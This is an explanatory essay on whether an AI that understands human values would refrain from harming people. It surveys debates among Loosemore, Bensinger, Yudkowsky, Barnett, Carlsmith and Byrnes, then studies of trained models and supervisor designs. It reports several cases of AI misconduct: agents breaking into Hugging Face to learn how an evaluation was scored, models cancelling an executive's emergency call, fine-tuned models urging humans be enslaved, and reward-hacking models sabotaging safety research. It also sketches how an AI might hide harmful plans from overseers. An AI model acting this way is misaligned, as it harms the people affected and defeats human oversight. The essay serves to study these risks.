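In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. The attack is therefore a comparable case, outside a simulation, of AI agents doing harm as a means to an end, though it did not involve killing.

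## Whether understanding people would stop an AI from harming them

An AI that understood people well enough to see a use for killing one would also understand that nobody had asked it to. If the factory AI could plan the manager's death and predict how the police would respond, it could surely work out that the company never wanted it to kill someone to make gearboxes. Some people think this makes the scenario incoherent.

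### Loosemore's objection

Loosemore (2014) gives a detailed version of the objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The title refers to a story in which an AI told to maximise human pleasure puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. Loosemore sees a glaring inconsistency in calling an AI superintelligent while supposing it believes that kindness might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. He says most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed such a plan.

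Loosemore thinks these stories assume that the AI can't doubt its own conclusions, an assumption he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. The AI concludes that it should use the drip, its programmers protest that something must have gone wrong, and it replies that it doesn't care. But a superintelligence would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. Loosemore argues that no coherent system could know all this and still treat its conclusions as beyond question. He expects an AI with this flaw to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

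In the design he prefers, many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can, so no single rule settles a decision. He says about seven billion people are working examples of this design, while there are no examples of a general intelligence based on rigid logic. The neural networks behind today's AI also resemble his design more than they resemble a logic engine. But those seven billion people include murderers, most of whom know that their victims object.

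### Knowing what people want and having it as a goal

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) answered an earlier version of the objection in his 2013 essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He grants that a superintelligence would understand what people meant by their instructions, perhaps better than they do, but argues that it would have no reason to act on that understanding unless its goal already referred to what they meant.

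An agent that plans with a world model can score each action a by

score(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

where P comes from the world model and U measures how well an outcome serves the goal. Suppose the factory AI predicts that it will ship 10,500 gearboxes next year if the manager dies and 10,000 if she lives. It also knows that the company would be horrified by her murder. If U is the number of gearboxes, the company's horror doesn't enter the calculation, and killing her scores higher. If U gives a very low score to anything that would horrify the company, the same knowledge rules the killing out.

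Other people's feelings can also matter indirectly, because someone who discovered the murder might shut the factory. With these figures, killing her would still score higher if the chance of a year's closure were below about 4.8%. An AI with this goal would therefore have a reason to hide what it was doing, and understanding people better would help it do so.

Loosemore's argument holds for an AI that is trying to do what its programmers meant but has misjudged what that is, because the programmers' protest is evidence that it has made a mistake. If an AI's goal is simply to ship gearboxes, their protest is not evidence that it has miscounted the gearboxes, so it has no error to correct.

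Bensinger argues that programmers can't rely on telling an AI to adopt better values once it is clever enough to understand them, because they would have to build this instruction into an early version that couldn't yet interpret it. They would need to specify how to recognise good values, and they might get that wrong. He accepts that an AI that really cared about its programmers' true intentions would be safe, but says that anyone who could build one would already have solved the problem.

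Loosemore and Eliezer Yudkowsky also disagree about code that makes an AI check its plans with its programmers. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might do so best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why an AI that must check before it acts would rewire anybody before checking. Loosemore is right if the check is a rule about which actions the AI may take, but Yudkowsky's worry applies if the programmers' approval is just another quantity to maximise.

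Understanding somebody's pain need not make an AI care about it, though some people hope that a deep enough understanding would. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, a page from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It could predict exactly how happy it would be if it rebuilt itself to enjoy happiness, but it wouldn't do so because it could also predict that it would then make fewer cubes. They compare this to a pill that would make a person obsessed with titanium cubes. Anyone who took it would be glad they had, but that is no reason to take it now. The argument doesn't establish how often understanding and care develop together in systems that learn from people.

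### Barnett's argument about GPT-4

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that GPT-4 weakened an older case for expecting disaster. He agrees that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values. His argument is about value identification, his term for having a function that anyone can consult to find out how good or bad an outcome is. Understanding human values isn't enough for this, because a system that understood them might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions in words people could read, and Barnett thought it was on the way to judging outcomes about as well as an average person.

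Barnett quotes earlier writings from MIRI to show that its researchers had expected this step to be hard. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares warned that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that its formal specification could match human intentions poorly. In a 2017 talk, he cited the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, calling it "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett observes that language models, unlike the broom, usually do what the user meant, so they both understand people's intentions and carry them out.

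Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He wrote that the complexity of human values mattered because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and that something complicated is harder and more dangerous to put there than something simple.

Another reply explained that the broom example was about how hard it is to define even a small task so that pursuing it as far as possible does no damage. The broom was never supposed to be bad at English. Suppose the factory AI has to deliver fifty gearboxes, and its score is 1 if at least fifty arrive and 0 otherwise. Once it has packed fifty-five, it might be 99.9% sure of success. Packing five more might raise that to 99.99%, so it keeps going, and its score never gives it a reason to stop. Barnett's supporters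 could answer that people give language models small tasks every day without this happening.

One participant summarised Barnett's position as saying that a very short piece of code can now direct an AI toward roughly human values by telling it to ask GPT what is good. Barnett accepted this summary as reasonably accurate. A critic replied that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and that nobody thinks this would make AI safe. Others objected that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model inside the AI could follow all of its reasoning. That is an advantage, but the AI would still have to act on the model's answer.

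Both sides therefore expect a powerful AI to understand human values, and both think that making it care about them is a further problem. They disagree about whether the older case also treated getting a usable description of those values as a major obstacle, and about how much having one now helps. Bensinger concedes that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to be this good with language so early. Barnett's critics say this skill justifies much more optimism only if somebody can explain how to use it. One participant suggested making AI systems reason in words that people can inspect, and a critic replied that such ideas might help a little but don't solve a major part of the problem.

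The two sides also disagree about what training can do. One critic argues that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that misunderstands chemistry will make bad predictions, but an AI can be an excellent chemist without valuing human welfare. Another participant replied that developers can correct preferences too, by rewarding good behaviour in as many examples as they like. The critic answered with the example of an AI that developers are training to value diamonds. If it instead wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds will help it do so, it may behave just as the developers hope, and training will not correct what it wants.

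Nobody in the discussion had a test that could settle whether GPT-4 has preferences or only predicts what people prefer. One participant who broadly sided with MIRI said that current language models do care about what we want, and that the main question is whether they would still care if they were much more powerful and pursued their goals much harder. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could make models that users can't trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

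### Human concepts and the pursuit of reward

MIRI's researchers have often compared training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who enjoyed sex because sex led to children, but people who learn this don't give up contraception. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith finds the comparison misleading in one respect. He points out that evolution couldn't have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. By contrast, a language model learns what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean early in its training, so later training can use those concepts.

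He accepts that a system can know what these words mean without caring about them, but thinks it is more likely to care about them if it learns the concepts early. He also takes some comfort from how well fairly simple training has worked, including in situations unlike those in training. He complains that people who worry about AI often count its bad behaviour as evidence but ignore its good behaviour.

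Carlsmith still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of today's systems are strange, and an AI's idea of harm could differ from ours in cases that training rarely covered. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this fatal. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they argue that an AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" could satisfy it in terrible ways, such as by granting every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction.

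Carlsmith largely agrees about an AI that remakes the world to suit its preferences, but thinks developers should instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as deceiving people or taking power from them. He compares it to a program that recognises cats in photographs. The program may classify cats somewhat differently from us, and a carefully altered picture can fool it, but it is reliable enough to be useful. Similarly, the factory AI could refuse to kill the manager without a perfect theory of human welfare, though it would have to refuse every time it could actually do it. He acknowledges that the AI might find a harmful option that its refusals didn't cover, and he thinks relying on such refusals in systems cleverer than people would be extremely dangerous.

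Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI designs, is much more pessimistic. His 2026 essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about agents that plan with a learned world model to get reward. Yann LeCun's proposed system is broadly of this type, and Byrnes thinks it has an unsolved safety problem.

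Byrnes reasons that a machine that can run a company for years or invent a new science must have some way of finding the rare actions that work. He thinks the only practical ways are to imitate skilled people or to search for whatever actions achieve its goals. An AI that searches this way will be ruthless unless its programmers find a way to prevent it. For example, an aversion to lying becomes an aversion to getting caught lying. People also plan ahead to get what they want, but evolution gave them social instincts, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to give an AI an equivalent.

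Byrnes agrees that today's language models are not ruthless by default, because he believes they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, most of whom aren't ruthless. He and Carlsmith are therefore mostly discussing different kinds of AI. Carlsmith is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability that begin with pretraining on human text, while Byrnes is writing about superintelligences that go far beyond anything in that text.

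They would disagree about language models that gradually become superintelligent through more reinforcement learning. A commenter suggested that such a system might keep the human-like goals it began with. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of AI systems spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box, trying to develop new sciences without any help. He thinks they would have to choose which new ideas to keep by what the ideas achieve, and that the influence of the original human text would fade over the centuries. The argument is plausible for the box, but it is little help in estimating how much of that influence would remain after a few years of training. Reinforcement learning already makes language models exploit the wording of their tasks more often, which is some evidence for Byrnes, although most of those models still refuse many harmful requests.

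### Evidence from trained models

In 2025 Jiachen Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They compared the models' internal activity on different kinds of request and found one pattern that tracked harmfulness and another that tracked refusal. Adding the harmfulness pattern to the models' activity on a harmless request made them classify it as harmful, while adding the refusal pattern usually made them refuse the request but still classify it as harmless.

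Some tricks for getting forbidden answers worked by weakening the refusal pattern, but the model still registered the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to comply with harmful requests barely changed which requests it internally registered as harmful. A model can therefore recognise harm and help with it anyway, much as the models in *Agentic Misalignment* described the danger to the executive and then cancelled his emergency call. However, the harmfulness pattern might partly reflect a request's topic, and it wouldn't necessarily let a model predict who would get hurt.

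Knowledge can also affect how motives spread. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. It said that AIs should enslave humans, and it advised a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills. The model had learned nothing new about pills from the code, so the training had probably changed what it was willing to do with knowledge it already had.

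When the researchers used the same flawed code but had the user request it for a computer security class, the model didn't become hostile. The two sets of examples differed in what the code implied about the assistant's attitude to the user. An AI that didn't know bad code can hurt people would have had no reason to treat the two sets differently.

Researchers at OpenAI later looked inside models with this problem and found a feature associated with morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening the feature made a model behave worse, and weakening it improved the model's behavior. They could also reverse most of the bad behavior with a few hundred good examples. This suggests that a model trained on one kind of misconduct may adopt the sort of character that people associate with that misconduct. The same process can also improve behavior, since the models that Tice and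 colleagues trained on stories of well-behaved AI chose harmful actions much less often.

Anthropic researchers found a similar effect in late 2025 with reinforcement learning. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more likely to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. These results support Carlsmith's view that human concepts can shape an AI's motives, but those concepts can lead to cruel motives as well as kind ones. All the models were language models trained on human text, so the experiments don't test the kind of agent that worries Byrnes most.

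### A world model without goals

If knowledge is dangerous only when something acts on it, developers could try to build an AI that understands the world but has no goals. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed this in the 2025 paper "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks". One part of their "Scientist AI" would form theories that explain the data and estimate how probable each theory is, and the other would use the theories to answer questions. The system might correctly report that a manager's death would raise a factory's output, but it would not have the goal of raising output.

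Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it to supervise AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate

P(harm | action) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

and block the action if the result was too high. Suppose the factory AI wants to cancel an emergency call. There is a 95% chance that the call is a drill, in which case cancelling it is harmless, and a 5% chance that it is real, in which case there is a 40% chance that somebody dies. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%, so a supervisor with a limit of one in a thousand would block the cancellation. A supervisor that considered only the most probable theory would allow it.

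The main objection is that somebody could easily turn such a system into an agent. The company could ask it which of a thousand possible orders would lead to the most gearboxes, send that order to the machines, and repeat this every minute. The system would still have no goal, but the whole arrangement would pursue gearboxes, and the plan that produced the most might include the manager's death. Companies would also have a reason to do this. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outcompete systems that only give advice, because agents can act without waiting for a person and can learn by choosing what to try next.

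Bengio and colleagues want the Scientist AI to supervise agents, partly because they expect that others may build agents despite the risk. The Scientist AI could do this only if the agents couldn't bypass it and the company kept the limit strict. A company that lost money whenever the supervisor blocked an order would have a reason to relax the limit.
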